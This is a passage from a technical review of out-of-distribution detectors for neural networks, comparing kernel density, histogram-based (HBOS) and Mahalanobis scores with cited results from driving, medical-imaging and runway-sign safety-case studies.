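A modern network layer may have 512 channels, and the reason a joint estimate over all of them fails is a trade-off in the bandwidth. Wide bumps blur the density, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴ if the density is smooth. Narrow bumps leave few stored examples near any given input, and the error from that is proportional to 1/(n·hᵈ), since the number of examples within one bandwidth shrinks with hᵈ. The two errors balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)). The expected squared error then falls in proportion to

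n^(−4/(4+d))

| Dimensions d | Error falls as | Error left after a million times more data | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 0.0016% | 2.4 times |
| 12 | n^(−1/4) | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 24 | n^(−1/7) | 14% | 128 times |
| 512 | n^(−1/129) | 90% | about 7 × 10³⁸ times |

At 512 dimensions, a million times more data removes only a tenth of the error. A cleverer estimator would not help, because the Carnegie Mellon notes state a theorem that no method can beat this rate for every smooth density. Another way to see the problem is to ask how much data would match the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of online notes, puts it at about six times as many for three dimensions. The same formula gives 2.5 million examples for Bishop's 12. (These calculations ignore constants that also change with d.)

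Shalizi concludes that only special assumptions about the distribution can overcome this. That is slightly too pessimistic for OOD detection, because a detector only needs to rank inputs in a useful order, which doesn't require accurate densities.

In high dimensions, the nearest stored example tends to dominate the sum. If the bandwidth is 1 and the two nearest examples are at distances 5 and 6, the nearer one contributes about 245 times as much. The score is then roughly the squared distance to the nearest example divided by 2h², plus a constant. Such a detector may work well even where p̂(x) is a very poor estimate of the density.

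### One density per channel

Erdil and colleagues avoided the joint estimate by fitting a separate one-dimensional density to each channel. Their detector, published in 2020, works as follows:

1. Average each channel of each layer to a single number, and store these numbers for 5,000 randomly chosen training images.
2. For each channel, set a bandwidth from the distances between stored values and their k-th nearest neighbours. The candidates for k run from 1 to 50, and the winner is the one that best separates held-out ID images from adversarial versions of them.
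3. For a new image x, estimate the density p̂_lc(x) in every channel c of every layer l.
4. Add up the densities with weights α_lc and reverse the sign: S(x) = −Σ α_lc · p̂_lc(x).

The weights come from a logistic regression classifier trained to distinguish ID training images from adversarial copies. Erdil and colleagues made each copy by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increased the network's error. This procedure requires no OOD data and works for any task with a measurable error, so they call the method task-agnostic.

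Each density has only one dimension, so 5,000 examples are plenty. Engineers could even calculate such a density in advance and store it as a table, much as a histogram does. The drawback is that the score treats channels one at a time. The logistic regression weights can allow for two channels that carry the same information, which supports, in a limited sense, Erdil and colleagues' argument that the regression accounts for dependencies between channels. But the score still can't react to a rare combination of values that are each common, like the (2, −2) input in the Mahalanobis example.

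Erdil and colleagues tested all four combinations of density model (Gaussian or KDE) and input (whole layer or single channel) to find out which choice mattered. The table shows the share of OOD images missed (FPR95) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects, and LSUN and iSUN contain scenes.

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | Gaussian, whole layer | KDE, whole layer | Gaussian, per channel | KDE, per channel |
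|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 55.7% | 15.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 59.0% | 24.3% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| LSUN | 64.7% | 28.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| iSUN | 63.3% | 29.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Average | 60.7% | 24.5% | 30.0% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

Most of the gain came from treating channels separately. This cut the Gaussian's average miss rate from 24.5% to 9.6%, and replacing the Gaussian with KDE lowered it by less than one more percentage point. KDE did worse on house numbers. The comparison between whole-layer and per-channel detectors doesn't fully isolate the effect of separating channels, because the whole-layer Gaussian is the full 2018 Mahalanobis detector, which uses class labels and altered inputs, and the per-channel detectors use neither.

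On CIFAR-10, the per-channel KDE missed between 3.8% and 8.4% of the same four sets, fewer than any of the six rival detectors. KDE on whole layers missed even fewer, between 2.4% and 5.1%. The error rates for high dimensions do not predict this result. Perhaps the nearest stored examples rank inputs well even though the estimated density is wrong.

Some of the published results are also unstable. The CIFAR-10 detector missed 6.5% of house numbers with 5,000 stored images, but 19.3% with 2,000 and 17.2% with 7,000, so the reported 6.5% looks partly like luck. Erdil and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to the number of stored images, which is fair for the other CIFAR-10 test sets but not for the house numbers.

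The strength of the adversarial change matters more. For CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, the kernel density detector's misses were 7.6% at the chosen strength, 52.0% at the weakest one tried and 31.1% at the strongest. The Mahalanobis detector's misses stayed between 22.7% and 26.6% over the same range. Erdil and colleagues chose the strength using only adversarial images, which worked well here, but a safety team would have to trust that this works equally well for the inputs its own system encounters.

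### Brain scans

The case for KDE is strongest when there are no image classes to fit Gaussians to. Erdil and colleagues trained two segmentation networks on T1-weighted brain scans, one on scans from a Caltech site and the other on scans from the Human Connectome Project (HCP). They tested whether detectors could recognise scans from other sources, including T2-weighted ones.

The per-channel KDE had the highest AUROC in all six pairings of a network with an OOD set, with values between 0.89 and 0.97. For the Caltech network with HCP T1 scans as the OOD set, it reached 0.94, compared with 0.76 for Bishop's method applied to the raw images and at most 0.55 for the other four methods.

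Bishop's method was inconsistent. It ranked second on all three OOD sets when trained on the Caltech scans, but when trained on the HCP scans it had an AUROC of 0.17 on Caltech images, far worse than guessing, and detected none of them. This is roughly what one would fear from a joint density over thousands of pixels.

Three competing methods relied on a separate network trained for another task, such as predicting how far a scan had been rotated. They performed badly because those networks also worked well on unfamiliar scans. The rotation network trained on HCP scans was about 75% accurate on both ID and OOD images, so its confidence could not distinguish them.

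These results are good by the standards of 2020, but a hospital could not rely on them. In the pairing with an AUROC of 0.94, the detector still missed 43% of the OOD scans at the 95% threshold. The lowest miss rate across the six pairings was 12%. The test sets were also small, with 21 patients each.

Erdil and colleagues also compared computing times on CIFAR-10. Their detector was slower than softmax confidence but faster than the 2018 Mahalanobis method. The slow step in that method was altering each input. People now use the plain Mahalanobis score, which skips this step, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the two approaches compare in speed today.

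### A small memory of typical scenes

Storing thousands of examples is awkward on a vehicle. In *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) kept only a few representative training images, which they call memories. Their detector compares whole images instead of feature vectors. It calculates the distance between two images from their structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and roughly matches how alike the images look to a person.

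To select the memories, the algorithm picks a training image at random, sets aside every image within a distance d of it, and repeats with the remainder until none is left. It then tries swapping memories for other training images and keeps a swap if it brings the training set closer to its nearest memories. At run time the detector finds the k memories nearest to the new frame and computes

p̂(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · K_h(distance from x to memory j)

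The weight wⱼ is the number of training images that memory j represents, divided by the total for all k memories. The Epanechnikov kernel is a parabola that falls to zero at the bandwidth h, so a frame farther than h from every memory has a density of zero. Because the weights add up to one, the result is a weighted average of the frame's similarity to the nearest memories. A rare type of scene with its own memory can score as normal, so the score is closer to a nearest-neighbour distance than to a strict density.

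Single frames are noisy, so the monitor raises an alarm only if at least τ of the last W frames fall below the density threshold. Yang, Kaur and colleagues tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with an emergency braking system whose network had been trained only on daytime scenes, light rain and cars ahead. They reduced 4,488 training images to 145 memories with a small d, or 36 with a larger one. The false alarms and misses below are counted per drive.

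| | 145 memories | 36 memories |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on normal drives | 0 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Heavy-rain drives missed | 2 of 74 | 0 or 1 of 74, depending on W |
| Drives with a cyclist ahead missed | 0 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| Time per frame | about 20 ms | about 6 ms |

The cyclist drives are the most informative because all 27 ended in a crash when nothing intervened. With 145 memories, the monitor raised the alarm before every collision. It also detected all 27 night drives and all 27 foggy ones, though in fog the alarm came 5 to 11 windows late on average. Both computation times fit within the 50 milliseconds between frames, but they were measured on a desktop graphics card.

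A second test used a small racing car that steered by laser scanner. Its controllers had trained in simulation, and on a real track some walls reflected the laser beams, which made them look like open space. At its best setting, the detector predicted 82% of the crashes, about 10 scans ahead on average. About 23% of its crash predictions were false.

These numbers are favourable because Yang, Kaur and colleagues chose W, τ, d and the density threshold empirically, and the tables list the settings that worked best. The simulated scenes also vary less than real roads do. The number of memories depends on how varied the training images are, so a city drive would surely need far more than 145.

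Unlike Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation lets engineers support a safety case by checking the monitor's decisions against real training images. When the monitor accepts a frame, an engineer can look at the nearest stored image. When it rejects a frame, the system can mark the pixels that differ most from that image, as it did with the cyclist in the cyclist example.

### Summaries of large pretrained networks

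A third way to avoid the dimension problem is to shrink the feature vector before estimating the density. *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) passes images through three large pretrained vision networks (CLIP, ViT-MSN and DINOv2). For each network, it calculates four statistics on how an image sits among a set of reference images, such as whether the image is at least as close to any reference image as that reference image's k-th nearest neighbour is. It then fits KDE to the resulting twelve statistics instead of the features, so the number of dimensions is back in the range where Bishop used KDE.

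They then fitted three models to these numbers: KDE, a Gaussian mixture (the sum of several Gaussians) and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, a near-OOD test, the KDE version reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.569 for the best earlier method without labels. The summary statistics are therefore very informative, and KDE can use them.

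KDE was nevertheless the weakest of the three models. On the CIFAR test, at the threshold that caught 95% of OOD images, the KDE version rejected 18.2% of ID images, the Gaussian mixture 9.7% and the support vector machine 9.1%. For knee scans from two different collections, the KDE version's false alarm rate averaged between 9% and 20% and varied widely over ten random seeds, while the other two models had no false alarms.

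Ganguly and colleagues write that KDE "struggles with sharp density variations", meaning places where tightly packed data sit next to sparse data. One fixed bandwidth cannot suit both. Two of their four statistics can only be 0 or 1, the sharpest variation possible, so their data were particularly poorly suited to a smooth kernel. Some versions of KDE use wider kernels in sparse regions, but they add more settings to justify.

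The detector also needs a batch of test images, because some of its statistics depend on the distances between them. This is fine for a hospital checking a new archive of scans, but it is a practical problem for a car, which has to judge each frame as it arrives and whose recent frames are nearly identical.

### Detectors from 2025

Some more recent detectors keep the stored examples but don't place a kernel on each one. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scales all feature vectors to unit length and uses the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. If that distance is r, then k of the n examples lie in a ball of volume proportional to rᵈ, so the estimated density is proportional to k/(n·rᵈ). Ranking inputs from smallest to largest r is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density. This method requires choosing k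 instead of a bandwidth, and the neighbourhood widens automatically where examples are sparse.

A detector that stores training examples also stores the unusual ones. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that extreme training features harm distance-based detectors, and that limiting those features improves detection. KDE has the same weakness in principle, because a mislabelled or corrupted training image gets a kernel like any other, which raises the estimated density around it and makes nearby inputs look familiar.

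For driving, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits Gaussian mixtures to the features of large pretrained networks. It also tests normalizing flows, which are neural networks trained to transform the data into a standard Gaussian. A Gaussian mixture lies between the two approaches compared above. With one component it is a single Gaussian, and with a small round component centred on every training example it is KDE with a Gaussian kernel. The study chooses the number of components with the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The density's shape still adapts to the data, but the detector doesn't have to store the training set.

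## The case for histogram-based outlier scores

A histogram keeps the shape of a density by storing only counts instead of the training set. Computer-security engineers used histograms to find anomalies in network traffic, where data sets are huge and results are needed immediately. Goldstein and Dengel (2012) turned this practice into a general algorithm, the Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS).

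### One histogram per feature

To fit the detector, engineers repeat three steps for each feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into k bins. A common rule of thumb sets k to the square root of the number of training examples.
2. Give each bin a height, which is the share of training examples in the bin divided by the bin's width.
3. Divide all the heights by the tallest one, so that the tallest bin has a height of 1.

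For a new input x, the detector looks up the height hᵢ of the bin that each feature's value falls in, and adds up the logarithms of the inverse heights:

S(x) = log(1/h₁) + log(1/h₂) + … + log(1/h_d)

A feature value that falls in the tallest bin of its histogram adds nothing to the score. With natural logarithms, a value in a bin one tenth as tall adds 2.3. Multiplying the inverse heights would rank inputs in the same order, but Goldstein and Dengel sum their logarithms because very large products are more prone to rounding errors.

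Step 3 only adds the same constant to every input's score, so the ranking would be the same without it. Despite the paper's claim, it does not give every feature equal weight, because a feature with a sharp peak and thin tails can still add far more to a score than a flat one.

The bins can have equal widths or equal counts. With equal counts, the algorithm sorts the training values and puts the same number in each bin, so a bin that covers a sparse stretch is wide and therefore low. Suppose 25 training values run from 0 to 100, but almost all are below 10. Five equal-width bins would each be 20 wide, so a value of 19 would get the same height as a value of 1. With equal counts, the narrowest bin might be 1 wide and the widest 80, which would make the widest 1/80 as high as the narrowest. Goldstein and Dengel recommend equal counts when the distribution is unknown or has long tails.

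### A worked example

Suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, and 25 training images. The square-root rule gives five bins per feature. The table shows invented counts for equal-width bins, with the scaled heights in brackets.

| Feature and range | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 to 10 | 1 (0.1) | 4 (0.4) | 10 (1) | 8 (0.8) | 2 (0.2) |
| B, 0 to 5 | 10 (1) | 8 (0.8) | 4 (0.4) | 2 (0.2) | 1 (0.1) |
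| C, −5 to 5 | 2 (0.2) | 5 (0.5) | 10 (1) | 6 (0.6) | 2 (0.2) |

Five new inputs then get these scores:

| Input (A, B, C) | Heights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (7, 1.5, 2) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.1, 1, 1 | 2.30 |
| (1, 4.5, 4) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 6.21 |
| (5, 0.5, 6) | 1, 1, 0 | infinite |

With a threshold of 3, the detector accepts the first three inputs and rejects the other two. The third input has one rare value, which isn't enough for an alarm, while the fourth has three. The last input has common values for A and B, but no training image had a C value above 5, so the histogram's height there is zero and the input's score is infinite.

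### What the independence assumption buys

Adding up the features' separate scores is correct if the features are independent. The joint density is then the product of the marginal densities, and the total score is the negative logarithm of that product plus a constant. For three independent features, three one-dimensional histograms therefore contain the same information as one three-dimensional histogram.

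A joint histogram for the example would have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells, and 25 images would leave at least 100 of them empty. The separate histograms need only 15 heights. With 100 features and ten bins each, separate histograms need 1,000 heights, while a joint histogram would have 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Every training image contributes to each separate histogram, so these densities don't become harder to estimate as features are added, unlike the joint density in kernel density estimation.

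Fitting is also fast. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of records for equal-width bins, and only slightly faster for equal-count bins, which require sorting. On a million records with 15 features, Goldstein and Dengel's algorithm took 38 seconds, while local outlier factor (LOF), a widely used nearest-neighbour method, took 23 hours and 46 minutes. LOF is a slow baseline, though, because it searches for every record's neighbours among all the others.

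The algorithm gives up accuracy on some problems. Goldstein and Dengel compared it with ten others on three small data sets, using the best settings for each algorithm. On breast-cancer records it reached an AUROC of 0.991, close to the best result of 0.992. On a set of pen-written digits with outliers far from everything else, it reached 0.92, better than LOF but well below the best result of 0.99. On a version with local outliers, which are unusual only compared with their immediate neighbours, it reached 0.77, while eight of the nine other algorithms that could run exceeded 0.96. Near-OOD inputs may well resemble these local outliers. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) attributes the weakness to the fact that the method cannot capture interactions between features.

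### How MathWorks applies it to a network

Features in a network are rarely independent, so applying the score to them takes some preparation. MathWorks' *networkDistributionDiscriminator* documents one way to do it. It is a function in a verification library for MATLAB, the company's programming environment, and it works as follows:

1. Run the ID images through the network and record the output of one or more chosen layers. Flatten each output into one long list, keeping every position in every channel.
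2. Rotate these lists into principal components, and divide the variance of each component by the largest variance.
3. Drop every component whose relative variance is not above a cutoff, by default 0.001.
4. Build a histogram with roughly equal-count bins for each remaining component, and scale its tallest bin to 1.
5. For a new image, apply the same rotation, look up the heights, and add their logarithms over all components and layers.

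MathWorks' score is the negative of S(x), so it runs from minus infinity to 0 and a low value means an unusual input.

The rotation makes the independence assumption more plausible, because principal components are uncorrelated. If class A from the Mahalanobis example were the whole training set, the input (2, −2) would look ordinary in each original feature. After the rotation, however, it would lie 6.3 standard deviations from the mean along the second component, where there would almost certainly be no training images. Uncorrelated components can still depend on one another nonlinearly, and MathWorks warns that the method can then give poor results.

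The result is closely related to Mahalanobis distance. If a component is Gaussian with variance λ, the height at an offset l from the mean is exp(−l²/2λ), so the component adds l²/2λ to the score. Summed over all components, these terms equal half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean. The histograms therefore generalise a single Gaussian fitted without class labels by letting each component have its own shape, including lopsided or two-peaked shapes that a Gaussian would misrepresent.

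Another difference is the variance cutoff, which by default removes components whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest. Plain Mahalanobis distance keeps these components and divides by their tiny variances. Ren and colleagues found that the low-variance components mostly obscured the difference between ID and OOD inputs, which supports removing them. But without them, the detector will miss an unfamiliar image that stands out only in a direction where training images hardly vary.

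Histogram-based scoring doesn't need class labels or a softmax layer, so engineers can apply it to networks that locate objects or predict a number. The library's three softmax-based scores work only for classifiers with a single output. Histogram scores also suit less common designs, such as the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (which learns a curve for each connection) in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms* (2025).

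Histogram-based scores suit a safety case mainly because an assessor can inspect the whole model. Each component's histogram fits on a page, and after an alarm an engineer can list the components that added most to the score and see how many training images fell in the same bins. After the rotation, the detector only compares numbers, looks up heights in a table and adds. However, the components are as hard to relate to the image as they are with Mahalanobis distance.

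The rotation is the most computationally intensive part of the model. Flattening a layer without averaging its channels can leave hundreds of thousands of numbers per image. MathWorks warns that finding the principal components of a large layer can be slow or use up the computer's memory, and suggests choosing a smaller layer.

### A score of minus infinity

In MathWorks' version, one component outside its histogram gives the whole image a score of minus infinity, however ordinary the other components are. Goldstein and Dengel didn't face this problem because they scored the same records they had built the histograms from, so each record fell in a bin that contained at least itself.

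As a safety rule, this has some appeal. It amounts to a range check on every component, and the explanation for an alarm is simply that no training image had a value so high or so low. But a new ID image can also exceed a range. If a component's values vary continuously, the chance that a new one falls outside the range of n training values is 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. For several independent components, the chance that at least one is out of range rises quickly:

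| Training images | 10 components | 50 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 11% | 43% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

No finite threshold can remove these false alarms, because the images already have the lowest possible score. The detector also cannot rank them, so an image that falls slightly outside a range gets the same score as one that is nothing like the training data. A team with few training images should therefore keep few components.

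Other implementations give empty bins a finite score. PyOD, an open-source Python library for outlier detection, adds 0.1 to every bin height before taking the logarithm (Zhao, *Source code for pyod.models.hbos*). A value up to half a bin width outside the histogram's range gets the score of the nearest end bin. Any value farther out gets the score of that feature's bin with the lowest height.

This prevents minor excesses from causing alarms, but it may do the same for large ones. In the worked example, ignoring the added 0.1, an input of (5, 0.5, 60) would get a height of 0.2 for C and a score of 1.6. That is lower than the 2.3 for (1, 0.5, 0), whose values all lie within the training range.

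The added 0.1 also makes a feature's influence on the score depend on its units, because Zhao's code uses densities as bin heights and doesn't scale the tallest bin to 1. Suppose ten bins cover a range of 1,000 and half the training values fall in one of them. That bin has a density of 0.005, so after the addition it is hardly distinguishable from an empty one, and the feature has almost no influence on the score. If the range is 0.01 instead, the same bin has a density of 500. Anyone who uses this version on network features should first bring them to a common scale.

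*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a model that stores boxes marking the range of each feature, much like histograms with a single bin. Its score increases with how far a value falls outside the range. Combining this score with ordinary histograms inside the range seems a sensible design for a safety monitor, since it would keep the information about rare values and still distinguish an out-of-range value of 6 from one of 60.

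### The kernel alternative

The score also jumps at bin edges. In the worked example, changing feature A from 3.99 to 4.01 raises the height from 0.4 to 1 and lowers the score by 0.92. When engineers convert a detector to code for an embedded device, small rounding differences can push a value across an edge, so the device may accept an image that the development computer rejected. This would be a problem for a safety case whose test results come from the development computer.

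For this reason, MathWorks now recommends the kernel version it added in release R2026a for deployment. This version replaces each histogram with a one-dimensional kernel density estimate and keeps the rotation, the cutoff and the sum of logarithms. The function then simplifies each estimated curve with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which removes points that lie close to a straight line between the points it keeps. At run time, the detector interpolates between the remaining points.

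The device therefore stores a short list of points for each component instead of the training examples, and reading a height takes little more work than with a histogram. Most of the extra work is done when engineers build the detector. The kernel version still assumes independence, and it still returns minus infinity if the estimated density of any component is zero. Now that the library offers the kernel version, the histogram's remaining advantages are that it is quicker to build and easier to check by hand.

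### The vehicle-detector example

MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Data Discriminator for YOLO v4 Object Detector* demonstrates the histogram score on a network that finds vehicles in photographs. The example uses 177 of 295 images (60%) both to train the network and to build the histograms. The threshold accepts at least 95% of these 177 images. The example creates OOD inputs by altering the same images in three ways.

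| Altered images | AUROC | Accepted as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 0.74 | 61% (108 of 177) |
| Upside down | 0.96 | 16% (29 of 177) |
| Inverted brightness and colour | 0.89 | 35% (62 of 177) |

The result for mirrored images is probably the least worrying, although it looks the worst, because a mirrored car is still a car. The example shows the network's output for one photograph, and the network missed the car only in the upside-down and inverted versions. If it also finds the cars in the other mirrored images, mirrored images should count as ID, and the 39% of them that the detector rejected are false alarms. The inverted images are more worrying because the detector accepted about a third of them.

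The example doesn't test the detector on new ID images. The detector accepted 95.5% of the ID images used to build the histograms and set the threshold, which only confirms that the threshold was set as intended. New photographs can fall outside the histograms, unlike the images used to build them. With 177 training images and 50 independent components, the detector would reject 43% of new ID photographs for that reason alone. The real rate could be much lower or higher, because the example doesn't include the number of components kept. The AUROC values are probably too high as well, because they compare the altered images with the same 177 originals.

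MathWorks could easily have run a fairer test by scoring the other 118 images as new ID inputs, since they were already set aside to check the network during training. It does test on new data in another example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, about faults in a simulated chemical plant. A threshold set there to accept 95% of the training data accepted 94.6% of the new ID data. But that example uses softmax confidence, so it provides no evidence about histograms.

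The vehicle example also includes a test of the independence assumption using the rank correlation between every pair of components, and no correlation is significant. This check is useful in a safety case, but with 177 images it has little power after the strict correction for testing many pairs, and rank correlation can miss relationships that rise and then fall.

The other demonstration is no stronger. In MathWorks' *HBOSDistributionDiscriminator* example, the detector rejects 98% of handwritten digits with reduced contrast. But the software chose the threshold using those same altered digits, and the example doesn't include the number of normal digits the detector rejected.

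### The runway-sign classifier

The most developed safety case study connected with this library is a camera system that reads runway and taxiway signs. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions, each with a design assurance level (DAL) that determines how much evidence the aviation software standard DO-178C requires.

| Version | What the system does | Level |
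|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Tells the pilot what the signs say | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew or brakes, for example if the aircraft crosses a holding position without approval | C |
| Autonomy | Helps the aircraft taxi without a pilot | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

The levels depend on the harm a failure could cause, which Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* lists as minor for D, major for C, hazardous for B and catastrophic for A. A level D system must meet 26 of the standard's objectives and a level A system 71, according to *Incorporating Machine Learning Models into Safety-Critical Systems*, a March 2024 MathWorks talk. At level D, engineers can treat the neural network as a black box and test only whether its outputs are accurate enough.

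Dmitriev and colleagues, who had already built the level D version, reached level C by running two different networks side by side. Aviation practice allows two sufficiently independent level D components to form a level C system. One network is a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB, the other a Faster R-CNN detector written in Python. Different people developed them, using images from two different flight simulators, to reduce the chance that both would make the same mistake.

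A component that the paper also calls a safety monitor then compares the two outputs. It passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign and the area their boxes share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

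The monitor that supports the level C argument uses no OOD score, histogram-based or otherwise, and never compares the image with the training data. If both networks misread an unfamiliar sign in the same way, the monitor will pass on the wrong answer.

MathWorks uses the histogram score in its own adaptation of the system. In the company's talk, product manager Lucas Garcia introduces it as the way to recognise unfamiliar runway images. The training images cover fair weather, rain, snow and fog, but not smog. A run-time monitor shows a green lamp for in-distribution images and a red one for out-of-distribution images, and it shows red for most smog images. The talk gives no rates of misses or false alarms, and all the images come from a simulator. It presents the comparison of two networks separately, as the route to level C.

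MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* is a step closer to a real device because it generates code for the OOD detector, which can then monitor the network at runtime, though the page doesn't specify which score the detector uses. The histogram score could add most to the level C design by catching images on which both networks give the same wrong answer, but neither demonstration tests whether it does.

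## What each detector misses when its assumptions fail

Each detector replaces the training data with a simpler description. Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Histogram scores assume that the features are independent. Kernel density estimation (KDE) assumes only that the density changes little within one bandwidth, but it needs enough stored examples near every ordinary input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* orders existing detectors similarly, from compact parametric models to ones that rely on nearby training examples. Features from a real network rarely satisfy any of these assumptions exactly, so the choice of detector depends partly on which wrong assumption does the least harm.

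### Three small data sets

Three invented data sets, each with 1,000 training examples, make the failures easy to see:

- **Correlated pair:** two Gaussian features, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9.
- **Two clusters:** one feature, with half the examples around −3 and half around +3, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster.
- **Ring:** two features, with examples in every direction at a distance of about 3 from the centre (standard deviation 0.3).

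The table compares an ordinary input with an odd one in each case. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from a single mean. The KDE score is the logarithm of the ratio of the peak joint density to the joint density at the input, with a bandwidth of 0.3. "Alarm" marks a score that would be rejected by a threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The values come from the exact distributions, except that a histogram bin counts as empty if 1,000 examples would almost certainly leave it empty.

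| Data set | Input | Mahalanobis | Histograms | Histograms after rotation | Joint KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pair | (1.5, 1.5), ordinary | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Correlated pair | (1.5, −1.5), odd | 45, alarm | 2.3 | infinite, alarm | 11.8, alarm |
| Two clusters | 3, ordinary | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters | 0, odd | 0 | infinite, alarm | infinite, alarm | 12.5, alarm |
| Ring | (3, 0), ordinary | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
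| Ring | (0, 0), odd | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 21.8, alarm |

In the correlated pair, plain histograms give the two inputs the same score because 1.5 and −1.5 are equally common values of either feature. About one in eight in-distribution inputs scores higher than both.

Rotating the features into principal components fixes this. The components are the scaled sum and difference of the two features, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The odd input lies 6.7 standard deviations out along the difference, where there are no training examples. This fix works only if the detector keeps the difference component. If the correlation were 0.999, the difference would have 0.05% of the sum's variance, and MathWorks' default cutoff of 0.1% would remove it, along with the only evidence that the input is odd.

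If the training data form two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, a single Gaussian has its mean at 0, so Mahalanobis distance rates the empty point midway between them as the most normal. Using a separate mean for each class fixes this if each cluster is a labelled class. The shared variance is then 0.25, and the squared Mahalanobis distance from 0 to either mean is 36. But a single class can also contain two clusters, for example if "traffic sign" covers both daylight and night images. The class mean then falls between the clusters, and the detector accepts inputs there.

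A split class also weakens the detector for the other classes, because all classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose one of ten equally common classes has these two clusters, and the other nine each have a single cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared variance rises from 0.25 to 1.15. An input four standard deviations from the mean of an ordinary class then has a squared distance of 3.5 instead of 16.

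Both the Gaussian and the histograms fail on the ring. Its two features are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction, so rotating them doesn't help. The centre has a common value in each feature, and about 8% of ID inputs have a higher histogram score than the centre, mostly because they lie slightly outside the ring. Features could form a ring if they changed smoothly as a car turned through a full circle in front of the camera.

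Only a joint density estimate detects that the centre of the ring is out of distribution, and only with a sensible bandwidth. At bandwidths above about 2.1, the kernels fill the hole and the centre becomes the densest point. MathWorks' kernel option would miss the centre because it estimates the density of each principal component separately. MathWorks also warns that using several layers can increase the number of dependent features.

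A compromise is to add a two-dimensional histogram for every pair of features, as *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* does. The added histograms caught outliers that single-feature histograms had missed in two toy data sets much like the correlated pair and the two clusters, where the outliers had ordinary values in each feature. Across 17 benchmark data sets, AUROC rose on ten, including from 0.70 to 0.85 on one called glass, and fell on six. On two sets of handwritten digits it dropped from 0.83 to 0.63 and from 0.61 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching about 2.1 million for 2,048 features. If normal data form a hollow sphere in three features, an outlier at its center would still go undetected, because the data fill a disc in any two of those features.

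A test on ID data would not reveal that the Gaussian and the histograms accept odd inputs, since the false alarm rate stays at 5%. KDE with too narrow a bandwidth rejects ordinary inputs, which a team would see as soon as it scored new ID images. A joint kernel estimate is therefore the safest choice for two or three features. With hundreds of features, the dimension problem makes it impractical, and the practical choice is between a Gaussian and separate densities for rotated features.

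### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis detector can also fail when the features really are Gaussian, because it relies on an estimated covariance matrix. If a class has n examples and D features, the examples vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions. When n is no larger than D, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least one direction, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed. An ImageNet class has about 1,000 images, but 2,048 ResNet features would require at least 2,049.

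More examples than features is enough for an inverse but not for a good one. For Gaussian features, the training examples have an average squared distance of D, while new examples from the same distribution average roughly

D · n / (n − D)

With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new in-distribution input is about 3,330 instead of 2,000. The estimated covariance matrix understates the variance in some directions, and new inputs vary more along those directions than the training examples did.

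Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated the effect in a simulation of that size. A threshold taken from the training examples would have rejected nearly all new ID inputs. OOD inputs stood out only if their (unsquared) distance exceeded about 62, although a typical ID distance under the true covariance is about 45. With 20,000 examples, the distance needed to stand out fell to about 50. A robust estimator, designed to ignore outliers in the training data, widened the gap between training and new examples.

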